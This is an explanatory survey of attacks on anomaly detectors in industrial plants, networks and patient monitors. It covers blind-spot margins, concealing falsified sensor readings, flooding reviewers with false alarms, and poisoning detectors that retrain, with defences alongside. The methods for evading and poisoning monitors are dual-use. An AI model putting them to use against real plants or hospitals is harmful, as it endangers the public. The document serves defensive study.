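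Let the vector b hold the attacker's changes. The detector computes a residual, a list of numbers that measure inconsistency, and raises an alarm when the residual gets too large. The matrix J gives the rate at which each part of the residual responds to each change, and the vector u gives the rate at which the prediction moves in the harmful direction. A small b therefore shifts the residual by about Jb and the prediction by about uᵀb. Chebolu and colleagues define the task-conditioned visibility margin as

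$$\Gamma = \min_{u^{\top}b\,=\,1} \lVert Jb \rVert$$

This is the smallest change in the residual that an attacker must cause for each unit of harm. (The full definition also weights the parts of the residual by their noise, which makes no difference if they are already standardised.) If some harmful change leaves the residual unmoved, then Γ = 0 and the detector is blind to first order, meaning that it doesn't respond to small changes in that direction. Otherwise the margin has a closed form:

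$$\Gamma^2 = \frac{1}{u^{\top}A^{+}u}, \qquad A = J^{\top}J$$

where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A, which equals the ordinary inverse when one exists. The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. For any b that does one unit of harm,

$$1 = (u^{\top}b)^2 \le (u^{\top}A^{+}u)\,(b^{\top}Ab) = (u^{\top}A^{+}u)\,\lVert Jb \rVert^2$$

so ‖Jb‖² can't be smaller than 1/(uᵀA⁺u), and Chebolu and colleagues show that one choice of b reaches this bound.

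Take a detector with two inputs and

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & \varepsilon \end{pmatrix}, \qquad 0 < \varepsilon < 1$$

Here ε is the residual's sensitivity to the second input, not the perturbation budget. One prediction depends only on the first input, with u = (1, 0), and another depends equally strongly on the second, with u = (0, 1). Changing either input by 1 does one unit of harm, but the residual moves by 1 for the first input and by ε for the second, so the margins are 1 and ε. If ε = 0.01 and everything stays linear, a detector that tolerates a residual change of 0.1 would allow 0.1 units of harm through the first input and 10 units through the second.

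A PCA detector cannot detect changes along any of its principal directions. The same geometry is familiar in power-grid security. As Chebolu and colleagues recount, Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in 2009 that an attacker who knows a grid's measurement model can falsify its readings without changing the residual that operators use to find bad data. The newer work extends the idea to learned detectors and measures harm by the effect on a particular prediction.

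### An audit of a hydraulic rig

Chebolu and colleagues audited a detector on data from a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. They summarised each channel with five statistics, such as its mean and maximum, giving 85 features for each of 2,205 working cycles. Four models predicted the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The detector used PCA and monitored the eight directions in which the data normally vary least. The attacker could rescale and shift the readings of any channel they controlled.

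The detector worked reasonably well by the usual tests. It had a false-alarm rate of 3.18% and flagged 82.8% of random corruptions to a single channel. Chebolu and colleagues then paired subsets of one to four channels with each of the four predictions, and found that the detector was blind to first order on 64.7% of these pairs.

The two percentages aren't directly comparable, since random corruptions affected one channel and most of the subsets had three or four channels. An attacker with more channels has more ways to make changes that cancel out in the residual. Each channel gives the attacker two controls, scale and shift, so four channels give eight. A detector that monitors four directions or fewer can't constrain all eight, and such detectors were blind on at least 98.9% of pairs. Monitoring all 85 directions removed every exact blind spot.

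How much a blind spot matters depends on the prediction. For an attacker who controlled one temperature sensor and one vibration sensor, the margin was about 450 times smaller for the accumulator prediction than for the cooler prediction, even though the detector and sensors were the same. When Chebolu and colleagues carried out the attacks, the accumulator prediction moved by 0.130 standardised units and the cooler prediction by 0.0008.

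They also compared several attacks on one or two channels, where no change was exactly invisible to the detector. Attacks that only maximised harm set off the alarm in at least 94.8% of cases. Attacks along the detector's least visible direction set it off in a median of 36.5% of cases, but caused new, falsely reassuring predictions in only 5.1% to 7.3%. Attacks that took both the detector and the prediction into account caused such predictions in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, with a median alarm rate of 49.2%. On four of the five data splits, these combined attacks caused more false reassurance without an alarm than the purely stealthy attacks did, mainly when the attacker could make only small changes.

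The audit also covered two neural detectors, GDN, which uses a graph neural network, and TranAD, which uses a transformer. Neither had an exact blind direction in 128 combinations of channels and predictions, but attacks still succeeded against 24 to 34 combinations per data split for GDN and 24 to 39 for TranAD. The margins ranged from 0.0029 to 1138 for GDN and from 0.010 to 3112 for TranAD. A unit of harm therefore had to produce less than 1/300,000 as much evidence in each detector's worst-protected combination as in its best-protected one.

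#### Using the margin to decide what to check

A defender can use the margin to choose which sources to verify first. Calculating it takes about 85 microseconds, roughly a seventieth of the time needed to optimise one attack. In a test on 680 held-out cases, of which 94 were real failures, checking the ten cases with the lowest margins found a median of four failures. Checking ten cases in random order found none, and checking the ten whose normal scores were closest to the threshold found two.

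A simpler ranking, based only on how strongly each prediction responds to the attacker's changes, also found four, so the evidence doesn't show that the margin is better at choosing what to check. The margin does give the defender an explanation, because it shows which changes the detector fails to constrain. In a second test, on district crop yields in India, a linear detector had six harmful blind subsets out of 31. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced them to two, and adding one on acreage removed them all.

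The margin describes only small changes around one operating state. For a small harm Δ, Chebolu and colleagues prove that the least possible evidence is ΓΔ plus an error of order Δ². Larger changes can behave differently, and a normal reading may already be close to the threshold. When they pooled results from the rig across operating states and attacks, the margin was almost uncorrelated with the harm done (−0.075). They therefore treat a low margin as a reason to test a subset, and count a failure only after an attack has succeeded against the full system.

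### Concealing an attack on a water network

In earlier work on industrial plants, *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2020) studied whether an attacker could hide an anomaly that was already under way. Controllers in such plants read the sensors, operate the pumps and valves, and report to a central monitoring system. The attacker interferes with the water supply and falsifies some of these reports. The process itself stays abnormal, which avoids the problem of an altered anomaly becoming a normal input.

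The experiments used BATADAL, which contains simulated data on 43 variables from a water distribution network, and WADI, which contains readings from 82 sensors in a working testbed in Singapore. The main target was an autoencoder that flagged a time step when its reconstruction error, averaged over a short window, passed a threshold.

Erba and colleagues compared three ways of concealing the attack. A replay attacker replaces current readings with ones recorded on an earlier, normal day. A white-box attacker knows the detector and looks for values within each sensor's normal range that lower the reconstruction error. A black-box attacker knows only that the plant uses a deep-learning detector, and trains a separate autoencoder on intercepted normal data to turn abnormal readings into plausible ones. This attacker never queries the plant's detector, because a failed query could raise an alarm.

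The table gives the detector's recall, the share of abnormal time steps it flagged. In the last two rows, the attacker could alter only the readings handled by one controller.

| Readings altered | Dataset | No concealment | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| All | WADI | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| One controller's | BATADAL | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
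| One controller's | WADI | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

An attacker who controlled every reading could hide an attack very well by replaying old data. But when Erba and colleagues replayed only selected readings in BATADAL, the detector raised more alarms than it did with no concealment, until they controlled about 40 of the 43 readings. They put this threshold at 95% of the readings.

When an attacker replays only some of the readings, the replayed values no longer fit the live ones. In their review, Ruff and colleagues call this a contextual anomaly, one that is abnormal only in its context, such as a freezing day in the Amazon rainforest. In a water network, a report that a pump is off may be ordinary, but not when a live meter shows water flowing through it. The detector has learned how the readings vary together, so a partial replay adds an inconsistency to the anomaly the attacker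 was trying to hide.

The 95% figure isn't a general rule. On WADI, replaying three or more well-chosen readings lowered recall. Even in BATADAL, replaying the readings of a single controller reduced recall from 0.60 to 0.36. The effect depends on which readings the attacker controls and how closely they are tied to the rest.

An attacker who accounts for these relationships needs much less access. On WADI, the white-box attack reduced recall from 0.68 to 0.12 by altering 4 of the 82 readings. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes a similar result by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid attacks on a water-treatment system by compromising an average of 2.87 of its 12 monitored sensors.

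The attacks also transferred between models. Erba and colleagues took the concealed BATADAL readings produced by the black-box attacker's autoencoder and gave them to two other detectors, a recurrent network (LSTM) and a convolutional one. Recall fell for both. The LSTM was more vulnerable than the original autoencoder detector, and the convolutional network about as vulnerable. All three had learned the same physical process, so readings that evaded one tended to evade the others. On the hydraulic rig, Chebolu and colleagues also found that attacks transferred. Those designed with full knowledge of the models had a median harm of 0.155, and those designed on a substitute with a different architecture still achieved 0.089.

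Erba and colleagues then ran the detector live on the WADI testbed. It caught four of five physical manipulations when the researchers left the readings unaltered, and none when they falsified the readings to hide the manipulations. The black-box method took about 5 milliseconds per time step, far less than the ten seconds between readings. The test favoured the attacker, who could alter every reading, and the researchers simulated the falsification instead of breaking into the controllers.

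The detector wasn't strong even before any concealment, when it missed 40% of abnormal time steps in BATADAL. Recall here is the share of abnormal time steps flagged rather than of whole attacks detected. An attack that lasts 50 hours covers 200 time steps at one reading every 15 minutes. At a recall of 0.14, the detector would still flag about 28 of them if the rate applied evenly, and an operator might respond to the first.

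### When the plant also has fixed rules

Industrial plants rarely rely on a neural detector alone. Their controllers often contain rules that sensor readings and actuator states must satisfy. For example, an inlet valve must be open 12 seconds after a tank's level falls to 500 millimetres. In *Adversarial Attacks and Mitigation for Anomaly Detectors of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested whether an attacker could get past both the detector and the rules.

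Researchers attacked detectors for WADI and for SWaT, a small but working water-treatment plant. Each detector used an LSTM to predict the plant's next state and added up the prediction errors over time. The attacker was an insider who knew the LSTM completely and could alter the data passing between the sensors and the controllers. This attacker used a version of the signed attack to hide real attacks and to cause false alarms.

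On SWaT, the detector's accuracy fell from 89.40% to 28.84%. This figure, which Jia and colleagues emphasise, combines missed attacks with false alarms. Precision (the share of alarms that were correct) and recall separate the two:

| Attack on SWaT | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 89.40% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 1% noise on sensors | 52.38% | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 10% noise on sensors, plus changes to actuators | 28.84% | 0.12 | 0.84 |
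| The same, adapted to pass the rules | 39.56% | 0.14 | 0.76 |

The attack that lowered the detector's accuracy most did so through false alarms and hid few additional anomalies, since recall was still 0.84. The mildest attack, which changed sensor readings by 1% and left the actuators alone, hid far more, reducing recall from 0.86 to 0.53. On WADI, where recall was 0.70 before the attacks, none reduced it below 0.65. The study is therefore much stronger evidence that an insider can disrupt a detector than that they can evade it.

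The fixed rules worked against an attacker who ignored them. SWaT's rule checker caught 88.12% of the altered data, and the detector's accuracy on the data that got through recovered to 86.11%. One rule was involved in 71.28% of the catches and seven of the 23 never caught anything, which suggests that the protection depended heavily on a few relationships.

Jia and colleagues then adapted the attack by searching for combinations of actuator values that passed the rules. The attacker didn't know the rules, only whether a given set of data passed. Accuracy fell to 39.56%, but the attacker needed a way to test the data without being noticed, since a failed attempt on the live plant could raise an alarm. Jia and colleagues also didn't investigate whether any of these attacks could break the plant, and both their testbeds are smaller than industrial plants.

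### What physical limits leave open

An attacker can often change every pixel of a photograph independently, but the readings from an industrial plant obey physical relationships. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that this makes the possible attacks substantially different from conventional adversarial examples. These relationships limit the attacker's choices, but they also show which false readings will look plausible.

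*Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) learns linear relationships from normal data and constrains its attack to preserve them. If c·x stays nearly constant across normal readings x, a perturbation δ must satisfy c·δ = 0. In the pipe with two meters, inflow minus outflow is always zero, so a false increase at one end needs an equal increase at the other. This moves the readings along the line where the PCA detector's score is zero, so a perturbation that obeys the physics can go undetected.

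The room this leaves an attacker seems to vary a lot between plants. With the same perturbation budget, the method's efficacy score was 91.2 on SWaT and 25.6 on WADI, although the two datasets differ in more than their physical relationships. Other attacks restrict PGD to physically consistent changes, because detectors reject readings that don't fit together. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) reviews this work and points out that nobody has measured how much a hard conservation law, such as inflow equalling outflow, limits the attacker.

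Limits on access are easier to enforce. Erba and colleagues say that fully authenticating sensor signals would stop their attack between the sensors and the monitoring system, but would somewhat impair normal operation. But many plants contain decades-old equipment that supports neither authentication nor encryption, and an attacker could also break into the computer that runs the detector and alter the data there. Authenticating the values may not be enough either, since *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes an attack that leaves every value intact and changes only the data's arrival times.

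A real plant may also be harder to monitor than the simulations researchers use to test detectors. Blakely tested 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that circulates liquid sodium, setting the false-alarm rate at 0.1%. The tests used disturbances that imitated attacks but kept each sensor within its allowed range. On the simulator, at moderate severity, classical methods caught every instance of six of the seven disturbances, and neural detectors caught at least 89% of the instances of two. Detection rates fell unevenly on the real plant, where the neural detectors did worst. Blakely hadn't optimised the disturbances against any detector, so an attacker on a real plant may sometimes get past a neural detector without knowing anything about it.

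## What does an attacker gain by triggering false alarms?

An attacker who can't lower an anomaly's score may still be able to hide it among false alarms. The detector flags the anomaly, but nobody looks at it in time. This can work because people have to check the alarms and often already have more than they can handle.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose a network detector scores 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are real anomalies. It catches 99% of them and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. That gives 99 real alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so only about 9% of the alarms are real. Most people would guess a much higher share because they overlook how rare anomalies are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

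Bayes' theorem gives the share directly:

$$P(\text{anomaly}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{d\,b}{d\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Here b is the base rate, the proportion of events that are anomalous, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. When b is tiny, f matters far more than d. In the example, perfect detection would raise the share of alarms that are real from 9.0% to 9.1%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 16.5%.

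Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to a site with a few dozen computers. The site logged a million records and suffered two intrusions a day, and each intrusion left traces in ten records. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. At 1 in 100,000, 66% would be real, or 58% if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson concluded that a useful detector needed a rate below 1 in 100,000, and that published anomaly detectors missed this target by orders of magnitude. Those detectors predate deep learning, but the arithmetic applies to any detector.

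The acceptable false alarm rate depends on the volume of data. At Blakely's rate of 0.1%, a plant that scores one reading a minute would get one or two false alarms a day, which a control room could handle.

Suppose the network's security team can check 200 alarms a day and picks them at random. It finds about 18 of the 99 real ones. If an attacker adds 10,000 false alarms, the team finds about 2 of the 99. The detector still flags 99 of the 100 anomalies, so its recall hasn't changed. To hide as many anomalies by evasion, the attacker would have to cut recall from 99% to about 9%.

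A detector that makes fewer mistakes on ordinary data doesn't solve this. At Axelsson's rate of 1 in 100,000, it would raise about ten false alarms a day on this network, and the team could check every alarm. With the attacker's 10,000 false alarms added, the team would again find about 2 real ones.

### Perturbed inputs and junk

Ordinary traffic sets off this detector once in a thousand events, so an attacker would have to send ten million ordinary events to cause 10,000 alarms. Inputs that reliably score above the threshold would cause as many alarms with far fewer events.

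One way to trigger false alarms is to perturb normal inputs with the signed attack. A robust detector can resist this. For example, if no perturbation within the budget can raise the score by more than 0.1, every normal input that scores more than 0.1 below the threshold will stay below it.

The other way is to send junk that really is unusual, such as malformed requests or pictures of static. Kloft and Laskov call this a "red herring" attack and leave it out of their analysis. No anomaly score, however robust, can prevent it, because a detector is supposed to flag such inputs. The attacker also has an unlimited supply of them, since anomalies can lie anywhere outside the normal region. These alarms aren't strictly false, but they take up just as much of a reviewer's time. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model, only a way to submit data, so the attack is much easier against a public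 web server than against a camera inside a factory.

Clements, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Rallying Adversarial Techniques against Deep Learning for Network Security*, measured false-alarm attacks and evasion separately. Their target was Kitsune, an intrusion detector that uses a group of small autoencoders to score more than 100 statistics about network traffic. They attacked 1,000 random benign inputs, and then 1,000 inputs that scored close to the threshold, which appear to have been malicious. The paper seems to swap the names of the two attacks, so this table follows its description of the inputs:

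| Attack method | False alarms: success | Total change needed | Evasion: success | Total change needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast gradient sign | 100% | 108 | 4% | 78 |
| Saliency map | 100% | 10.7 | 0% | – |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 7.4 | 100% | 22.0 |
| Elastic net | 100% | 4.9 | 100% | 21.7 |

All four attack methods caused false alarms every time, but only the two strongest could reliably evade the detector, and they needed three to four times as much change to the input as they did to cause a false alarm. Clements and colleagues suggest that the threshold lay much closer to the benign data than to the malicious data. Any threshold set just above the normal scores would tend to have the same weakness.

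These perturbations were large, however. Kitsune rescales each statistic so that its training values run from 0 to 1, and the elastic net attack typically changed a single statistic by about 4.5, more than four times the range seen in training. An input like that is arguably abnormal, which makes the attack more like sending junk than disguising a normal input. Clements and colleagues also altered the statistics directly instead of the packets, so they didn't show that an attacker could produce traffic with those values.

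*Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks Against Video Anomaly Detection Systems* (2022) tested a subtler attack on surveillance video, freezing one or two frames in every ten, too briefly for a viewer to notice. AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.795 for one detector and from 0.885 to 0.819 for another. The detectors' scoring signal also dipped often enough to suggest that an operator might see constant false alarms. However, an attacker with the necessary access to the video stream might prefer to replay old footage and hide an event.

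The attack by Jia and colleagues on the SWaT water plant is still the strongest evidence from a physical testbed. After the attack, about seven in eight alarms were false.

### What people do when there are too many alarms

Much of the evidence on how false alarms affect people comes from intensive care, where noisy sensors cause them rather than attackers. *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of alarms from patient monitors were false. Nurses had to respond to an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, and some ignored alarms or turned them off. According to *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, the US Food and Drug Administration has reported 566 alarm-related deaths.

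Training seems to help only modestly. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* recorded how intensive care nurses responded to alarms before and after an intervention based on a manual. Ineffective responses fell from 61.1% of alarms to 53.1%. A response counted as ineffective if a nurse silenced, ignored or deactivated the alarm without investigating, or responded late.

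In the introduction to their work on protecting medical models, Elnawawy and colleagues cite research at a children's hospital and say that false positives can be associated with slower responses to later alerts that do require action. This doesn't establish that false alarms cause the delay, since a busy ward could have both more alarms and slower responses. But it is plausible that they do, and an attacker could create the same problem by repeatedly setting off a detector for tampered glucose readings.

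Axelsson found no comparable experiments in computer security, so he relied on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. He took them to suggest that most operators would lose all faith in a system before half of its alarms were false. In the network example, 91% of alarms are false before the attack begins. Axelsson also cites a 1948 source for the advice that an intruder should tackle an alarm system during a facility's normal operation, when guards are used to false alarms and likely to be lax.

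An attacker may trigger false alarms to make the operator give up on the detector. Kloft and Laskov describe an attacker who sends so much nonsense data that the operator has to turn the system off. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a slower version, in which bad inputs make a model's owners lose confidence in it and waste time trying to fix it and doing its work by hand.

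Responding to alarms automatically avoids overworking human reviewers, but it gives attackers another way to do harm, and they need fewer false alarms when the response is more drastic. If a system blocks every account that triggers an alarm, anyone who can tamper with a customer's traffic can lock that customer out. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) warns that false positives could even make a system wipe important data.

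### How a higher threshold helps evasion

An operator who keeps the detector running will probably be tempted to raise its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and an attacker perturbs normal inputs until they score between 1.0 and 1.25. Raising the threshold to 1.3 stops these false alarms, but any anomaly that scores 1.2 then passes without a perturbation.

Raising the threshold also makes stronger anomalies easier to hide. To evade detection, an anomaly that scores 1.5 now has to lower its score by just over 0.2, instead of just over 0.5. If the absolute values of the score's gradient sum to 10, as in the earlier example, the perturbation budget needed drops from about 0.05 to about 0.02. The usual image budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), previously too small, is now large enough. The attacker can then stop triggering false alarms, because the threshold may well stay where it is.

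Some systems might raise the threshold automatically. Suppose the network detector resets its threshold each day so that only the top 0.1% of recent scores would have caused an alarm. If the attacker's 10,000 inputs all score higher than every real anomaly, they fill that top 0.1% several times over, and the new threshold is too high to catch any of the real anomalies.

A defender can also reduce false alarms by requiring two sensors to agree, but this gives an attacker another way to suppress real alarms. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins (2026), in *IoMT-SecAlarmBench*, measured both effects by inserting attacks into signals from 627 intensive care records. They had the unaltered signals, so they could tell whether an attack had created or suppressed an alarm. One of their monitors used only an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity. The other raised an alarm only if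 the ECG and a pulse sensor indicated the same problem. Both followed fixed rules instead of using a learned score.

An attacker who replaced part of the ECG with implausible values created alarms in 41% of cases on the first monitor and 2% on the second. But an attacker who controlled only the pulse sensor, and so couldn't affect the first monitor, suppressed 23% to 45% of the alarms that the second would otherwise have raised for patients in real danger. Replaying just two seconds of old pulse data suppressed 38%. These percentages are rough because they come from only 47 cases. But whatever a detector's other rules, if it needs both sensors to agree, an attacker who controls either one can block an alarm.

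The agreement rule made the monitor miss more real emergencies, even without an attack. The ECG monitor alone detected 88% of cases in which the heart had stopped, while the combined monitor detected 65%. For dangerously fast heartbeats, detection fell from 82% to 20%.

### Has anyone done this to a deployed detector?

There is little evidence from deployed systems. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes attackers who flood a system to waste analysts' time, but gives no example of an attack. The experiments on Kitsune, surveillance video and patient monitors all used recorded data, and SWaT is a testbed.

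This tells us little about how common such attacks are. A team whose alarms are already mostly false may not be able to tell a deliberate flood from a badly tuned detector, particularly if the number of alarms rises slowly. But a sudden flood warns the defender that something is wrong, which an intruder who could get in quietly would want to avoid. Barreno and colleagues suspected that attackers usually have easier ways to disrupt a service, and that still seems reasonable. False alarms are probably most useful to someone who needs a particular anomaly to go unchecked for a few hours.

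### Keeping alarms manageable

MITRE recommends limiting how many requests each user, account or device can make, over both short and long periods. If all 10,000 extra alarms came from one address, a limit of ten requests per address would remove nearly all of them. The attacker would need 1,000 addresses to trigger them all. MITRE warns that attackers may evade limits this way, or by rotating accounts and stealing credentials. The limit should apply to requests rather than alarms, because if the system only stops showing alarms from an address after the tenth, the attacker can send ten junk requests and then the real intrusion unseen.

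Grouping similar alarms can help a lot when the junk is repetitive. If the 10,000 extra alarms collapse into 50 groups and the original 1,099 stay separate, a team that checks 200 entries at random finds about 17 real anomalies, almost as many as before the attack. An attacker can respond by varying the junk so that it doesn't form groups, or by making it resemble the planned intrusion, so that the intrusion's alarm ends up in a group of thousands where a reviewer may open only one or two examples.

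Ranking alarms by anomaly score works well against normal inputs that the attacker has pushed just over the threshold, because they go to the bottom of the list. But ranking can be worse than checking at random when the attacker sends junk. If the junk outscores every real anomaly, 200 pieces are enough to occupy the whole team for the day, whereas with random checks the attacker would need 10,000 to reduce the team's finds to 2. If the team instead checked the top 100 alarms and another 100 at random, it would find about eight real anomalies despite the 200 pieces of junk, and the attacker would again have to send thousands.

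It may be better to rank alarms by the harm an intrusion could do, for example by putting those from a payment server first. The attacker can't change that ranking just by sending more anomalous data, but can still send junk data to the payment server if it accepts outside requests.

Responding automatically to every alarm is costly when most are false, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" as an alternative. Waiting reduces the harm from an isolated false alarm but gives a real intruder more time.

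A defender might also train a second model to discard alarms caused by an attacker. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins tested a classifier that sorted heart-monitor data into attacks, sensor faults and genuine medical events. It recognised attacks well (F1 score of 0.97), but it identified only 2 of 92 genuine events and labelled 71 as attacks. A hospital that used it to filter out malicious alarms would have discarded the alarms for most genuine medical events.

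## What happens when an attacker can influence what counts as normal?

A detector that never retrains can go out of date. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) cites a case in which an industrial testbed's behaviour changed so much between two recordings that a detector trained on the older one became useless. Retraining on new, unchecked data prevents this, but it also lets an attacker influence what the detector learns.

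Retraining only on data that raised no alarm prevents an attacker from adding the planned anomaly directly to the training data, but the attacker can still add inputs that score just below the alarm threshold. After retraining on these, the detector accepts slightly more anomalous inputs, and the attacker can repeat the process until the planned anomaly passes.

### Dragging the centre

Kloft and Laskov calculated how much poison this takes for a very simple detector. It averages its n training points to get a centre c, and raises an alarm for any input x that lies farther than r from it:

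$$\lVert x - c \rVert > r$$

The attacker wants the detector to accept an anomaly A that lies outside this ball. The attacker always knows c and r, and can add new points but can't alter or delete old ones. The detector updates its centre after every point it accepts.

The best point to add lies on the edge of the ball, in the direction of A. The detector would reject a point any farther out, and any other point in the ball would move the centre less towards A. Let the displacement D be the distance the centre has moved towards A, divided by r. A displacement of 0.5 hides an anomaly that was 1.5r from the original centre, and a displacement of 3 hides one that was 4r away.

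Suppose the detector remembers every point. The k-th attack point joins n + k − 1 others and lies r from the current centre, so it moves the centre by r/(n + k). After i attack points,

$$D_i = \sum_{k=1}^{i} \frac{1}{n+k} \;\le\; \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

The inequality holds because each term is smaller than the area under the curve 1/x between n + k − 1 and n + k. Solving for i shows that the attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points. This number grows exponentially with the displacement because each new point has less influence as the number of stored points grows.

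For the same reason, a detector with unlimited memory adapts ever more slowly to real changes. A detector with a fixed window of n points avoids this. In the version that is easiest to analyse, each new point gets a weight of 1/n and the old centre keeps the rest. Every attack point then moves the centre by r/n, no matter how many came before it:

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

With n = 1,000, the two formulas give:

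| Displacement | Attack points, unlimited memory | Attack points, fixed window |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 105 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 649 | 500 |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 |

Unlimited memory is a strong defence against distant anomalies, but it hardly helps against one that is already close to the edge.

Changing which old point the detector discards doesn't remove the problem. If it discards one at random, the average displacement is still i/n. Kloft and Laskov treat discarding the oldest point as essentially equivalent, but it can be worse at first, because the oldest points are normal ones that keep the centre near its original position. If those points average to the original centre, the displacement is (1 + 1/n)^i − 1, and the attacker needs about 406 points to reach 0.5 instead of 500.

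A detector could also discard the stored point nearest to the new one, which should preserve more variety. In simulations with n = 100, the displacement still grew linearly, and it grew faster when the data had more dimensions. Kloft and Laskov then attacked this version, with 250 training points, using real web requests and 20 exploits. The attacker had to overwrite at most 35% of the training set to hide an exploit, and some exploits needed no poisoning.

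### When normal data keeps arriving

So far, the attacker has supplied every new point. In practice, normal data usually keeps arriving too and pulls the centre back. Suppose each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, and normal points average out at the original centre. An attack point raises the displacement by 1/n, while a normal point lowers it by D/n on average. If i now counts all new points, the expected displacement follows

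$$E(D_{i+1}) = E(D_i) + \frac{\nu}{n} - \frac{1-\nu}{n}\,E(D_i)$$

The two effects balance when the displacement reaches

$$\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

The expected displacement starts at zero and rises towards this value without exceeding it. The formula gives the ratio of attack points to normal points, so an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can expect to move the centre by at most 0.053. With n = 1,000, the expected displacement is about 0.032 after 1,000 new points and 0.052 after 5,000, and further points add almost nothing. The attacker would need to supply a third of all data to reach an expected displacement of 0.5 and three quarters to reach 3.

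This result is much stronger than an exponential increase in effort, because prolonging the attack no longer helps the attacker. But it limits only the average displacement, so a single attack can get somewhat further by luck, especially when the window is small. It also assumes that normal behaviour stays centred on the same point and that every normal point lies within r of it.

The derivation also assumes that the detector keeps accepting all normal points even after its centre has moved, an assumption Kloft and Laskov call "rather artificial". In reality, some of those points would fall outside the ball and the detector would reject them. They would then stop pulling the centre back, and the attacker would supply a growing share of the data the detector accepts.

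### Halting when false alarms rise

Those rejected normal points are false alarms, so the defender can use them as a warning. Kloft and Laskov propose that if the false-alarm rate exceeds a limit α, the system should switch off learning and restore a safe version of the detector. If the normal data is also symmetric about its centre, the expected displacement then satisfies

$$E(D_i) \le \frac{\nu + \alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}$$

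With ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, the limit is 0.058, only slightly above the 0.053 that the artificial assumption gave. With α = 2.5%, it is 0.080.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on recorded web traffic. The 20 types of exploit lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the ball, so the formula implied that an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. The highest share was for the most distant exploit, which targeted Microsoft's web server. In a simulation, that attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

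An attacker would have to send a large number of requests to reach those shares on a busy site. On a site that gets 1,000 legitimate requests a day, however, about 179 extra requests a day would make up 15.2% of the traffic. The protection described by the theory applies only if the defender can limit the attacker's share.

The defender also needs a reliable estimate of the false-alarm rate. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, and checking it before the detector learns from it. However, an attacker can exploit a rule that halts learning. If the system counts every alarm on junk data as a false alarm, flooding it with junk will stop it from adapting, and its performance may then decline as normal behaviour changes.

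The theorems cover only this kind of detector. Deep SVDD, for example, also scores an input by its distance from a centre, but retraining it changes the neural network that produces the features. No simple formula describes how far a given number of attack points can move those features.

### Teaching PCA to ignore a direction

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* noted that earlier research on poisoning had covered only simple anomaly detectors, including one that used PCA. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) evaluated ways of poisoning a PCA detector for network intrusions and developed a defence.

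A PCA detector cannot detect changes along the directions of greatest variance, so an attacker can hide a planned anomaly by adding variance in its direction.

Suppose the last direction that PCA keeps has a variance of 1, and the attacker's direction has a variance of 0.01. The attacker supplies 10% of the training data, with half the points at +3 and half at −3 along the attacker's direction, and no variation along the other. The variance in the attacker's direction becomes 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 9 = 0.909, while the variance in the other falls to 0.9. PCA now keeps the attacker's direction instead, and an anomaly that lies along it scores zero.

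Such points would be 30 standard deviations from normal, so a detector that screens its training data would reject them at first. The attacker would have to start with small variations and widen them over several rounds of retraining. After the swap, the detector no longer ignores normal variation in the direction it dropped, so false alarms may rise, which might reveal the attack.

### Can an attacker boil the frog?

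*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tests whether gradual poisoning works on an autoencoder that monitors an industrial plant. The attacker controls one sensor and wants to cause physical damage, for example by reporting a low water level until a full tank overflows. The plant's controller and the detector receive the same reading, so the attacker can't send a false one to the controller and a harmless one to the detector.

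The attacker looks for a set of poisoned sequences P that solves

$$\min_{P} \; L(Y, w^*) \qquad \text{where} \qquad w^* = \arg\min_{w} \mathcal{L}(T \cup P, w)$$

Y is the planned attack, T is the existing training data and w* are the network's weights after retraining. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses poison so that the retrained network reconstructs the planned attack with low error. The attacker must also keep the poison and a set of normal validation data from raising any alarms.

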